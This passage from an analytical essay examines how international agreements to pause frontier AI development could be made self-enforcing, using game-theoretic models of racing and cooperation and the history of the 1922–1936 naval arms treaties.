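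The leader must also prefer restarting to waiting, or its threat to restart is not credible. It does with the illustrative payoffs, which put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40 percent. But Gan's simulation of the same scenario puts that risk at 80 percent, and the leader would then rather let the follower go ahead than join a race that would probably destroy both. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race safer, and the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less, so the countries stop paying for enough monitoring almost immediately, at month 0.1.

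The shrinking window itself survives these changes, because it follows from growing compute. The number of months is much less secure.

### Slowing the growth of compute

The most direct remedy is to limit the growth of compute. If neither country added any during the pause, the follower's catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months or more. Chip supply is unusually easy to restrict. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong essay from September 2026, points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. It produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. But a freeze would be expensive, since the same chips serve paying customers.

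A limit would also make the end of the pause safer. In Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a company that resumes after a pause has more compute than when it stopped and passes later milestones faster than it otherwise would have. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

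Better algorithms would keep shortening the window, though. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that, if past trends continue, the median algorithmic innovation in 2028 will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. This is a tenth of the hardware in the smaller hidden facility that investigators cannot rule out.

*AI breakout time* proposes setting the capability limit according to how long a violator would need to get from that limit to dangerous AI. It recommends a breakout time of two to three years, to be confident that the true figure is at least one. Tighter limits on chips would allow a more capable model with the same breakout time. If a better algorithm leaked, the authority running the pause could lower the permitted capability. The proposal accounts for AI progress speeding itself up, which makes a pause harder to protect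 at a high level of capability than at a low one. However, the essay predicts fully automated AI research within one to two years, so it proposes destroying some existing models to gain enough time. Governments might find that harder to accept than a limit on future models.

### Shorter terms and faster responses

A short pause limits how far a breach can get even if nobody detects it. At the start of the pause in Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to overtake the leader, so it cannot do so during a pause of less than a year. The countries could renew the pause, but each term would begin with more compute, so a second term would have to be shorter than about 8.6 months and a third shorter than about 6.5. These limits protect only the leader. The follower would still need assurance that the leader was not advancing in secret.

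Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that a fixed term followed by a vote on extension is easy to verify and has good precedents. However, developers who expect the vote to fail can spend the term preparing for a burst of development. The vote also makes it harder for cooperation to unravel backwards from a known end, because developers are uncertain which term will be the last.

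Finke also recommends that a country give four months' notice before withdrawing. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had begun to build one. The same rule would be harmful if it applied to a country responding to a secret breach. A four-month wait before restarting would leave Gan's agreement supportable only until about month 4, so a treaty would need to exempt that country from the notice period.

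Governments have often been slow to respond to violations of arms control. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) writes that the response is probably the weakest part of verification, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. After the first allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria, even arranging UN inspections took a long time. The Iran negotiators tried to prevent such delays by planning for sanctions to return without a Security Council vote that one country could block. Obama's interviewer pointed out that companies doing profitable business with Iran would resist their return.

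A leader in AI could restart development without anyone else's vote, and its data centres would already be running. Much of the delay would probably come from deciding whether the evidence of a breach was good enough. The two governments could save time by agreeing beforehand which findings would allow a restart, but a faster response would also make it easier for a false alarm to start a race. Gan avoids this trade-off by assuming that every finding is true.

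Harsher penalties would reduce the monitoring needed. In Gan's model, a violator that the other side catches in time gets the same payoff as in an ordinary race, which corresponds to Iklé's restorative response. If it also suffered a penalty worth 1.0, with no loss to the country imposing it, the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months and the agreement would be supportable until about month 30. Real penalties also burden the country imposing them. Iklé thought that a country hoping to deter violations had to show it would spend more on defence and risk fiercer military competition, and according to Roberts, he was pessimistic that governments would do so.

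## How many rivals have to take part

Most of the models discussed so far have two rivals. In a larger group, each member gets a smaller share of the joint gain, breaches are harder to trace, retaliation is harder to aim, and someone is more likely to refuse to take part.

A cartel shows the effect of the smaller share. Suppose n identical firms agree to keep their price high and split a total profit of 1 per period, so that each gets 1/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, and then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. In the grim-trigger formula, T is 1, C is 1/n and R is 0, so the agreement holds only if

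δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If a cheater can capture the entire market, each additional member lowers the reward for complying but leaves the reward for cheating unchanged. Few cheaters can capture that much, but a race for a decisive lead in AI could have similar payoffs.

With more parties, it also becomes more likely that at least one will break the agreement or be wrongly accused of doing so. In the table below, each party is assumed to comply independently 95 percent of the time, and monitoring is assumed to wrongly accuse each compliant party in 10 percent of periods.

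| Parties | Discount factor a cartel needs | Chance that all comply | Chance of at least one false alarm if all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 90% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 77% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 60% | 65% |

If ten parties act independently, each must be 99.5 percent likely to comply for there to be a 95 percent chance that all of them do. In practice, their decisions are linked, because one breach can provoke others and a good inspection system can keep all of them compliant.

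Sometimes the parties can tell that somebody has cheated but not who. In a two-firm cartel, an honest firm that sees the price fall has only one suspect, but in a ten-firm cartel it has nine. Even if it identifies the cheat, a price war meant as punishment also hurts the eight other firms that kept their word.

### Why few countries can sustain a demanding treaty

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a member of a large group gets only a small part of the benefit of its own contribution, and that the others hardly notice if it contributes nothing. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied similar reasoning to states in 1985. They argued that retaliation sustains cooperation only if states can identify a defector, direct punishment at it, and have enough reason to do so, and that these conditions are harder to meet with many players. Gan cites Axelrod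 and Keohane in arguing that a pause between two leading AI powers would benefit from having few players and a large shared stake.

The folk theorem seems to contradict Olson, because it implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, explains the difference. The theorem requires only that no country gains by abandoning a punishment on its own. But countries that negotiate treaties can also talk after a breach. If they would all be better off forgiving it, they will probably do so, and the threat to punish is therefore not credible.

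In Barrett's model, N countries each choose whether to cooperate. If z of them do, a cooperating country gets dz − c and a defecting one gets bz, where c is what a country loses by cooperating. Suppose b and d are both 3 and c is 4. Each country that cooperates then adds 3 to every country's payoff, including its own, but loses 4. A country that cheats has to make amends by cooperating for a period while the others defect.

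With two countries, the injured one gets 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving, so it punishes. With three, each injured country still gets 3 by punishing but would get 5 if all three went straight back to cooperating. They therefore forgive, and a country that expects forgiveness will cheat. In general, full cooperation is possible only if

N ≤ (b + c)/d,

which in this example allows two countries.

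With other payoffs, many more countries can cooperate. If b and d are 1 and c is 149, even 150 countries can cooperate fully, but each gives up 149 to receive benefits of 150, a net gain of only 1. With the first set of payoffs, 150 countries would gain 446 each if all cooperated, but no more than two could sustain full cooperation. Barrett concludes that a treaty can keep nearly every country cooperating only when the total gain from cooperation is small. Barrett had already reached a similarly pessimistic result with two other models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

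The problem remains even if every country keeps the treaties it signs. With five countries and the first set of payoffs, only two sign. They get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each. A third country would get 5 if it signed, so it does better to stay out. If all five signed, each would get 11.

Barrett assumes identical countries and benefits that nobody can be excluded from. AI rivals are unequal, which could help if the few most capable ones gain enough from restraint to hold back even if the rest don't. However, a rival that stayed out would enjoy the lower risk of catastrophe and also gain ground on those that held back, so staying out could be more tempting than in Barrett's model.

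### How the Montreal Protocol attracted almost everyone

Almost every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and compliance is nearly perfect. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, contrasts the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The United States rejected Kyoto, and in 2006 Canada's emissions were 28 percent above its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent, but it could escape the penalty by threatening not to take part in that period.

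Countries had much stronger incentives to act under Montreal than under Kyoto. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals that cause it was cheap by comparison. According to Barrett, every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. The companies that made the old chemicals were also the best placed to sell the new ones. Ronald Reagan welcomed the Senate's unanimous approval of Montreal, while a later presidential statement cited a 95–0 Senate vote as a reason to oppose Kyoto (Sunstein 2019, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*).

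For the rich countries, Montreal was close to a harmony game. The harder problems were to bring in poorer countries and to stop production from moving outside the treaty. Poorer countries received compensating payments and more time to comply. The treaty also restricted trade between members and non-members, which reversed the usual effect of numbers, because each new member left outsiders with fewer trading partners and made staying out more costly. Members also had a reason to apply the restrictions, which protected their own ban from being undercut.

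The countries in the Montreal Protocol never had to use its trade restrictions. Barrett attributes this to the credibility of the threat, but the restrictions would also have gone unused if most countries had wanted to join anyway. An AI agreement could copy the protocol's payments and trade restrictions. The cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals would be harder to match, because a company that gives up a more capable model has no equally profitable replacement to sell.

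### More teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful rivals are when they don't cooperate, whereas Barrett's countries decide whether to cooperate. Emery-Xu and colleagues later adapted this model for their study of two states. The original allows any number of teams, n, and the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. As in the two-state version, the winner's project succeeds with probability s, its level of safety, and a team values a rival's success at e less than its own, where e is the enmity between them.

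Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win. The cut also adds a risk of ε, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected cost is ε/n. When the gain equals the cost,

s = µ/(en),

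and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), as long as µ is less than en. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so each takes less care.

The formulas for all three levels of information give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-taking matters a lot, high enmity** (µ = 1, e = 1) | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
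| | Only their own | 67% | 83% |
| | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| **Skill matters more, lower enmity** (µ = 5, e = 0.5) | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| | Only their own | 3% | 1% |
| | Everyone's | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters more and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

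Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, but later models qualify this. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where luck also matters, knowing a rival's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. The results differ largely because the rivals can do different things with the information. Teams that choose their safety level once can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas firms that can change speed at any time can use it to enforce restraint.

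The finding about numbers has held up better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though the expected value of reaching human-level general AI is negative.

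Gan's model of competing AI companies gives a sense of the possible size of the effect:

| Racing companies | Share of compute spent on capability research | Months to the final milestone | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The levels are illustrative, because Gan chose the inputs to make the result for three companies match a published scenario. The increase comes entirely from incentives, because the model assumes that an extra company adds no danger if every company keeps the same research share. Each company counts only its own part of the danger. As the group grows, that part shrinks and the company has more rivals to win customers from. If every company chose the research share that was best for the group, the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

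The number of companies also affects how rivals respond if one slows down slightly. In Gan's model with n companies, the others slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than n(n − 2) times the value that each surviving company keeps whether it wins or not. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two companies, any prize is enough. With three, it must be more than 3 times that value, and with five, more than 15 times. A company that slows down is therefore less likely to lead others to do the same when it has more rivals.

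### Who could break an agreement on AI

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits but not the speed of development. Nvidia is mainly a chip supplier, which leaves five American developers. Fewer than five may be close enough to the frontier to matter, and the scenario behind Gan's numbers has three. Under the cartel formula, the required discount factor is 0.67 for three companies and 0.8 for five.

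Chinese developers are the next group. The AI Futures Project estimates that China lags by four to eight months, a figure for the country as a whole rather than for each company. China also has fewer advanced chips than the United States. Few newcomers are likely, because few organisations can obtain enough of these chips to train a leading model, though better algorithms could reduce the number needed.

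A pause agreement must include every developer that could reach the frozen frontier before the pause ends, so a longer pause tends to need more parties. In Gan's scenario, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader could pause for six months and stay ahead even if the follower never joined. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is long enough for developers that are now far behind to become serious rivals, so the two governments would have to restrain or recruit them too.

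A weak laggard may hold back without signing an agreement. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, such a laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the Montreal Protocol compensated poorer countries. This bargain could attract a country that wants the benefits of AI, but it offers less to one that wants to lead.

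### Holding the frontier and stopping the spread

Open-weight models make it harder to count the capable actors. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. A newcomer can start from a finished model instead of training its own. Developers also face commercial pressure to keep publishing. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes considerable demand for open-weight models and warns of the downsides of leaving that market to Chinese competitors.

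Openness could in principle reduce racing. If every company published its capability findings at once, no company could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals. Gan's model also counts only the companies in the race, while a published AI model is available to criminals and terrorists outside it.

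Restraint at the frontier requires only the few developers that could advance it or catch up in time to take part. Climate agreements are similar. Barrett observes that it makes no difference if Andorra and the Holy See stay out, because their emissions hardly affect the total. Keeping a capability out of everyone's hands is much harder, because one release is enough to spread it. If a model could help people make a biological weapon, a developer in Andorra could undo every other country's restraint by publishing the model's weights, and nobody could recall the copies.

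If 50 developers had such a model and each had a 1 percent chance of releasing it, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one did. A pause among the leaders could delay how soon 50 developers have the model, which would leave more time to prepare vaccines and other defences. Preventing a release would require nearly all 50 to be bound by the agreement and reliable enough to keep it.

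## The naval arms treaties of 1922 to 1936

Between 1922 and 1936, the five strongest naval powers limited their largest warships by treaty. They had no inspectors and no higher authority to punish a breach. Japan ended the arrangement by giving notice and leaving, as the rules allowed, so the case helps distinguish open withdrawal from secret cheating as ways of abandoning restraint.

After the First World War, Britain, Japan and the United States all planned to expand their fleets. According to the historian Roger Dingman (2010), Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the powers stop building these "capital ships" and scrap many of those they had. According to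 Arms Control Wonk (2012), Hughes offered to give up 846,000 tons of American ships, finished and unfinished, if Britain gave up 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000. In the final agreement, the United States gave up 771,000 tons.

### What the Washington treaty limited

The delegates signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these limits on total tonnage:

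| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Ratio for capital ships | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The fleets were to reach these totals gradually, as new ships replaced old ones. At the start, Britain kept 22 capital ships totalling 580,450 tons, the United States 18 totalling 500,650 tons and Japan 10 totalling 301,320 tons. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building one until November 1931. The three largest powers had to make their surplus ships unfit for war within six months and finish disposing of them within 18, usually by sinking them or breaking them up.

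The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones on most of their Pacific islands. The freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore.

Each power had to report the dates, displacement and main dimensions of its new capital ships and carriers, but nobody had a right to check the reports. The treaty ran until the end of 1936 and would continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. If one party left, the treaty ended for all five. A country that left openly therefore freed its rivals from the limits at the same time, and it could expect a race.

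### Why the rivals accepted

Cost was the most obvious reason. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning 1994) reports that the navy was the largest item in Japan's postwar budget and that naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, moderates in Japan accepted limits because a race would have heavily burdened the economy. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, expected American industry to win such a race. Japan therefore had reason to prefer an unequal agreement to none.

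The American threat to race was weaker than it sounded. President Warren Harding told Hughes that they would talk sweetly at first and, if the others refused, say "God damn you, it's a race!" But according to Fanning, Hughes knew that the American public would not approve large spending on arms. Some of the ships the United States was giving up might never have been funded by Congress anyway.

Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, goes further, arguing that the treaty followed a political direction all three governments had already taken. In 1919, for example, Britain had told its armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. If Costlow is right, the treaty was close to a harmony game, in which each side would hold back even without an agreement.

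The ratio was harder to settle than the principle. Japanese planners wanted a fleet 70 percent as large as the American one, and expected to fight the US Pacific and Atlantic fleets one after the other. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, helps explain why the difference between 70 and 60 percent mattered so much to them. In this model, the winner's surviving strength is the square root of the difference between the squares of the two sides' strengths. Suppose the United States has 10 units of strength, split evenly between two fleets. A Japanese fleet of 7 would defeat the first fleet and have √(49 − 25), or 4.9, left to fight the other 5, an almost even battle. A fleet of 6 would have only 3.3 left and would probably lose.

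Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of American battleship tonnage in return for the freeze on Pacific bases. An American fleet that crossed the ocean without forward bases would arrive weaker, so Japan could accept fewer battleships with less fear of attack. The freeze eased the security dilemma by making each navy stronger near home and weaker near its rivals. It also made the Philippines almost impossible to defend, as American naval officers complained. Fanning thinks Harding and Hughes probably knew the public would never pay to defend the islands anyway.

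American codebreakers also helped by reading Japan's cables during the conference. Dingman writes that the cables confirmed press reports about what it would take to get agreement on 60 percent, so Hughes could insist on that figure with less risk of wrecking the talks. Reading the cables made an agreement easier to reach, but it also helped the Americans obtain terms that many Japanese officers never accepted.

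### Competition moves to cruisers

Delegates at the Washington conference could not agree on totals for smaller ships. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would use against them. The treaty therefore limited each smaller warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build.

Navies soon treated the maximum size for a cruiser as the normal size. By Dingman's account, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage over the next few years as the United States and Japan combined. American admirals asked for 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Congress authorised eight but at first funded only two. As Fanning shows, the US Navy had favoured ships of about this size before the conference because it needed long range in the Pacific. The treaty's ban on new battleships then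 made cruisers more important.

The growth in cruisers is evidence that the treaty had some effect. If the powers had lost interest in naval competition, they should have held back in every class of ship, but they competed where the treaty allowed it. Tight budgets slowed the building of both cruisers and battleships, so the treaty probably explains only part of the restraint in battleships.

Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva in the summer of 1927 to negotiate limits on cruisers. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to guard its empire's sea routes, most of them small and armed with 6-inch guns. The United States wanted fewer, larger cruisers with 8-inch guns, and the talks deadlocked over this difference, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939*. An 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and needed machinery to load it, while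 a 6-inch shell weighed 100 pounds and could be loaded by hand and fired faster. It was unclear how many smaller cruisers were worth one larger one.

Poor diplomacy made the problem worse. The British accepted equality with the United States at some meetings and denied it at others. The Americans asked the British and Japanese to negotiate a compromise, then rejected it. One American admiral threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth". None of the three leaders had staked much prestige on success, and none tried to rescue the talks when they failed. The American government responded with the largest naval construction bill in a decade, which made the threat of a race more credible than it had been in 1921.

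After the Geneva conference, American officials proposed a "yardstick", a formula for comparing cruisers of different sizes and armament. Nobody ever used it, but Fanning credits the idea with restarting the talks. OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar problem comparing their models' perplexity.

### What London added in 1930

The stock market crash of October 1929 gave governments a new reason to save money, and the three powers reached an agreement in London the following April. The text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy. It also set these tonnage limits on smaller ships:

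| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four classes | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The overall figure left Japan 1,290 tons short of 70 percent, less than the weight of a large destroyer. The dispute was over heavy cruisers, which American and Japanese admirals thought essential in battle. To soften the 60 percent limit, the United States promised to build its last three heavy cruisers slowly. Japan would have 72 percent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage in 1935, and its share would fall to 60 percent only in 1938. This helped both governments answer their critics, but the treaty would look worse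 to Japan each year from 1935.

France and Italy did not accept these limits, and Britain could not safely restrict its cruisers for years if France could build as many as it liked. The negotiators therefore added an escalator clause. A party to the limits could exceed them if it believed that new ships built by a country not bound by them had materially affected its security. It first had to tell the other two parties how much it would build and why. They could then increase the same class in proportion. If Britain had added 15,000 tons of destroyers in response to French building, for example, the United States could also have added 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550.

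This clause let three countries make an agreement without waiting for all five. A party with a new worry could adjust its fleet and stay in the agreement, which it might otherwise have had to leave. The weakness was that each party judged its own needs. One outsider's building programme could also raise the limits for all three, even if only one had reason to fear it.

### How Japan left

The treaties divided the Japanese navy. The Treaty Faction, first led by Katō Tomosaburō, thought an unequal limit was better than a race Japan would lose. The Fleet Faction, under Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, wanted at least 70 percent of American strength. When Japan accepted 60 percent at Washington, Katō Kanji swore that war with America had begun that day. The Treaty Faction lost its strongest figure when Katō Tomosaburō, by then prime minister, died in 1923.

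The London treaty made the quarrel public. Prime Minister Hamaguchi, like the Treaty Faction, argued that Japan could not win an arms race. He needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks after the approval, a gunman shot him, and he died after months of illness. Katō Kanji had lost the vote but spent the following years driving treaty supporters out of influential posts. Japan also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations.

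On 19 December 1934 Japan's Privy Council approved the decision to leave the Washington treaty. *To Be Renounced* (1934), in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald, reported that senior naval officers were delighted and radioed the news to commanders at sea and abroad. Ten days later Japan gave formal notice, just in time to leave on the earliest date the treaty allowed. Saito, the ambassador in Washington, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but all had refused.

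The American reply was mild. Secretary of State Cordell Hull wrote in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Bingham)* that he wanted a firm but not provocative tone. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, but rejected Japan's view that countries with different defensive needs should have equal fleets. According to a telegram in the State Department records from the same week, Japan had a right to leave the naval treaty but had acted illegally by violating the Nine-Power Treaty, in which it had promised to respect China's territory.

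The limits stayed in force for another two years, which gave the other powers time to negotiate and prepare. When they met in London in December 1935, Japan demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

### The weak treaty of March 1936

The United States, Britain and France signed a replacement treaty on 25 March 1936. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited the size of individual ships but set no totals for fleets. Battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 14 inches, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers failed to accept it by April 1937. Each party had to give the others details of a new warship at least four months before starting to build it.

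The three signatories had to plan for Japan staying outside the treaty. If a non-member exceeded the limits on battleships, carriers or submarines, a member could announce that it would exceed them too, but it then had to consult the others for three months before doing so. Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit on guns, so that limit rose. In 1938 Japan declined to give assurances about the size of its new battleships, according to *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*, and the signatories raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. This was still well below the size of Japan's Yamato class, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. Foreign governments knew that Japan was building battleships but could not tell how large they were.

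### Violations without inspectors

Rivals could count each other's large warships fairly easily, which let them limit arms without exposing naval secrets to inspectors. Weight was harder to check. Italy reported that its Zara-class cruisers and Littorio-class battleships met the limits of 10,000 and 35,000 tons, but the cruisers displaced more than 11,000 tons and the battleships more than 40,000. Still, 5,000 hidden tons on a battleship equalled only about 1 percent of the American or British total, too little to change the balance between the main rivals.

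Designers also exploited the definitions. The Washington treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier Ryūjō to displace less. The London treaty then counted smaller carriers too. Tonnage did not include spare boiler water, and British engineers used it as part of the torpedo protection in their Nelson-class battleships.

France openly exceeded the 70,000 tons of new battleships that the Washington treaty allowed it when it began building the battleship Richelieu in 1935. When Britain objected, France pointed out that Britain had just signed an agreement with Germany that set aside the naval limits in the Treaty of Versailles.

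Fanning writes that intelligence services could check the size and number of battleships, but that the London limits were much harder to monitor because they covered several classes of ship. In 1933 American and British delegates discussed compliance because they were suspicious of Japan. They tentatively accepted a plan from the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, but dropped it because they could not agree on how to punish a violator.

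### Why the system collapsed

Hidden cheating contributed little to the collapse. The known violations were small, and the most serious by Italy and France came in the mid-1930s, when the system was already failing. Japan, whose departure ended the system, said openly that it wanted a larger share than the treaties allowed.

The rise of new naval powers explains more about Europe than about the Pacific. German rearmament alarmed France, and the Anglo-German agreement of 1935 gave the French a reason to ignore their own limit. But Britain signed that agreement after Japan had given notice of withdrawal. The timing also counts against technical change as an explanation for Japan's withdrawal. Fanning notes that the London negotiators almost ignored aircraft carriers and did not foresee how quickly aircraft would improve, so limits on surface ships came to matter less. Yet Japan used its freedom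 to build the largest battleships in history, which it would not have done if it had left because battleships were out of date.

The treaties had no penalty for leaving, which made it easier for Japan to withdraw. Japan lost only the other powers' restraint. That loss was serious, because the United States could outbuild Japan, and Japanese diplomats and generals warned the navy against provoking a race. President Franklin Roosevelt had already persuaded Congress in 1934 to approve more than a hundred ships. A further penalty probably would not have kept Japan in the treaties, since its government had already accepted hostility abroad in order to take Manchuria.

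The best explanation is that Japan's aims had changed because new people were making the decisions in Tokyo. Hamaguchi had preferred shared restraint to a race, but the Fleet Faction preferred a race to the old ratio, which turned a prisoner's dilemma into deadlock. Japan had two groups that ranked the outcomes differently and used the treaty in their struggle with each other, whereas game theory usually treats a state as one player with fixed preferences.

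Resentment of the ratio made it harder for the Treaty Faction to win that struggle. Dingman argues that years of bargaining had turned navies into measures of status, so Japan demanded equality for reasons that went beyond defence. He writes that Britain and the United States refused because they were convinced of their greater power and resources, and perhaps of their racial superiority. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* observes that the limits gave Japan important strategic benefits, although its naval leaders did not think so. Equal quotas could have left Japan worse off, because the United States had far more industry with which to fill its own.

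Economic ideas had also changed in all three countries. In the 1920s governments thought that spending less on arms would bring prosperity. By the mid-1930s they had seen deficit spending revive growth, and building warships created jobs, so the savings from restraint now looked like an economic loss. American and British leaders had fallback plans and no longer thought the treaties essential. They sent lower-ranking delegations to the last conference than to the one in 1930.

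The treaty's known expiry date seems to have done little harm by itself. If cooperation always unravelled backwards from a final round, the powers would have had no reason to scrap ships in the 1920s. They may have cooperated because the treaty would continue past 1936 unless someone gave notice, so nobody knew in 1922 that it would end then.

### Success or mistake

Historians disagree about whether the treaties did any good. Dingman reports general agreement today that they promoted harmony and reduced defence spending, but that competition continued in ship design and war planning. *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (Libertarian Institute, 2025), a review that draws on the naval historian John Jordan's work, argues that the Washington treaty achieved its limited aims and that it is unfair to call it a failure just because the Second World War followed. *Naval Arms Control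 Wins* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1991), published as the Cold War was ending, presented the treaties as an example of mutual benefit.

The American admiral and historian Samuel Eliot Morison took the opposite view, blaming the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless and so for the American lives lost in retaking them. His argument holds only if Congress would have fortified the islands had the treaty allowed it, which the budgets of the 1920s make doubtful. Many Japanese writers after the war concluded instead that Japan had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war by keeping them.

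The limits also affected how the navies fought. Without bases in the western Pacific, American officers redesigned their carriers and submarines for long distances, which helped them win. Japanese officers concentrated on a single decisive battle and the exact ratio they would need for it, and neglected intelligence and defence against submarines. Nobody intended these effects in 1922. They make it hard to judge the treaties by the outcome of the war, but the three main rivals still built almost no new battleships for a decade.

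### Where the comparison with AI holds

Battleships were easy to define and hard to hide, as the defence website 19FortyFive points out. They took years to build in shipyards that foreign observers could watch, so a rival that noticed a new hull had time to respond. Observers can also watch a data centre being built, but the model inside it is harder to define and easier to hide. In Gan's scenario, an AI race at full speed takes only 18 months, so a country that gave two years' notice of withdrawal, as Japan did, could finish the race before the notice expired if it ignored the limits in the meantime.

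When Japan left the Washington treaty, the limits ended for all parties on the same day, and Britain, France and the United States then chose to accept new ones. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is therefore only partly right to use the treaty as a warning about open exit, in which one party leaves and builds as it likes while its former partners remain constrained. An AI agreement could also free all parties when one leaves, but the notice period would have to be much shorter than two years and the others would need to be able to restart quickly.

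The move from battleships to cruisers is a closer parallel, because it resembles the shift to reinforcement learning that Kaplan expects under a limit on pretraining. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft superintelligence treaty, which would limit both pretraining and post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The draft would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations, and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ and post-training above 10²³. It resembles the London treaty more than the Washington one because it covers both stages.

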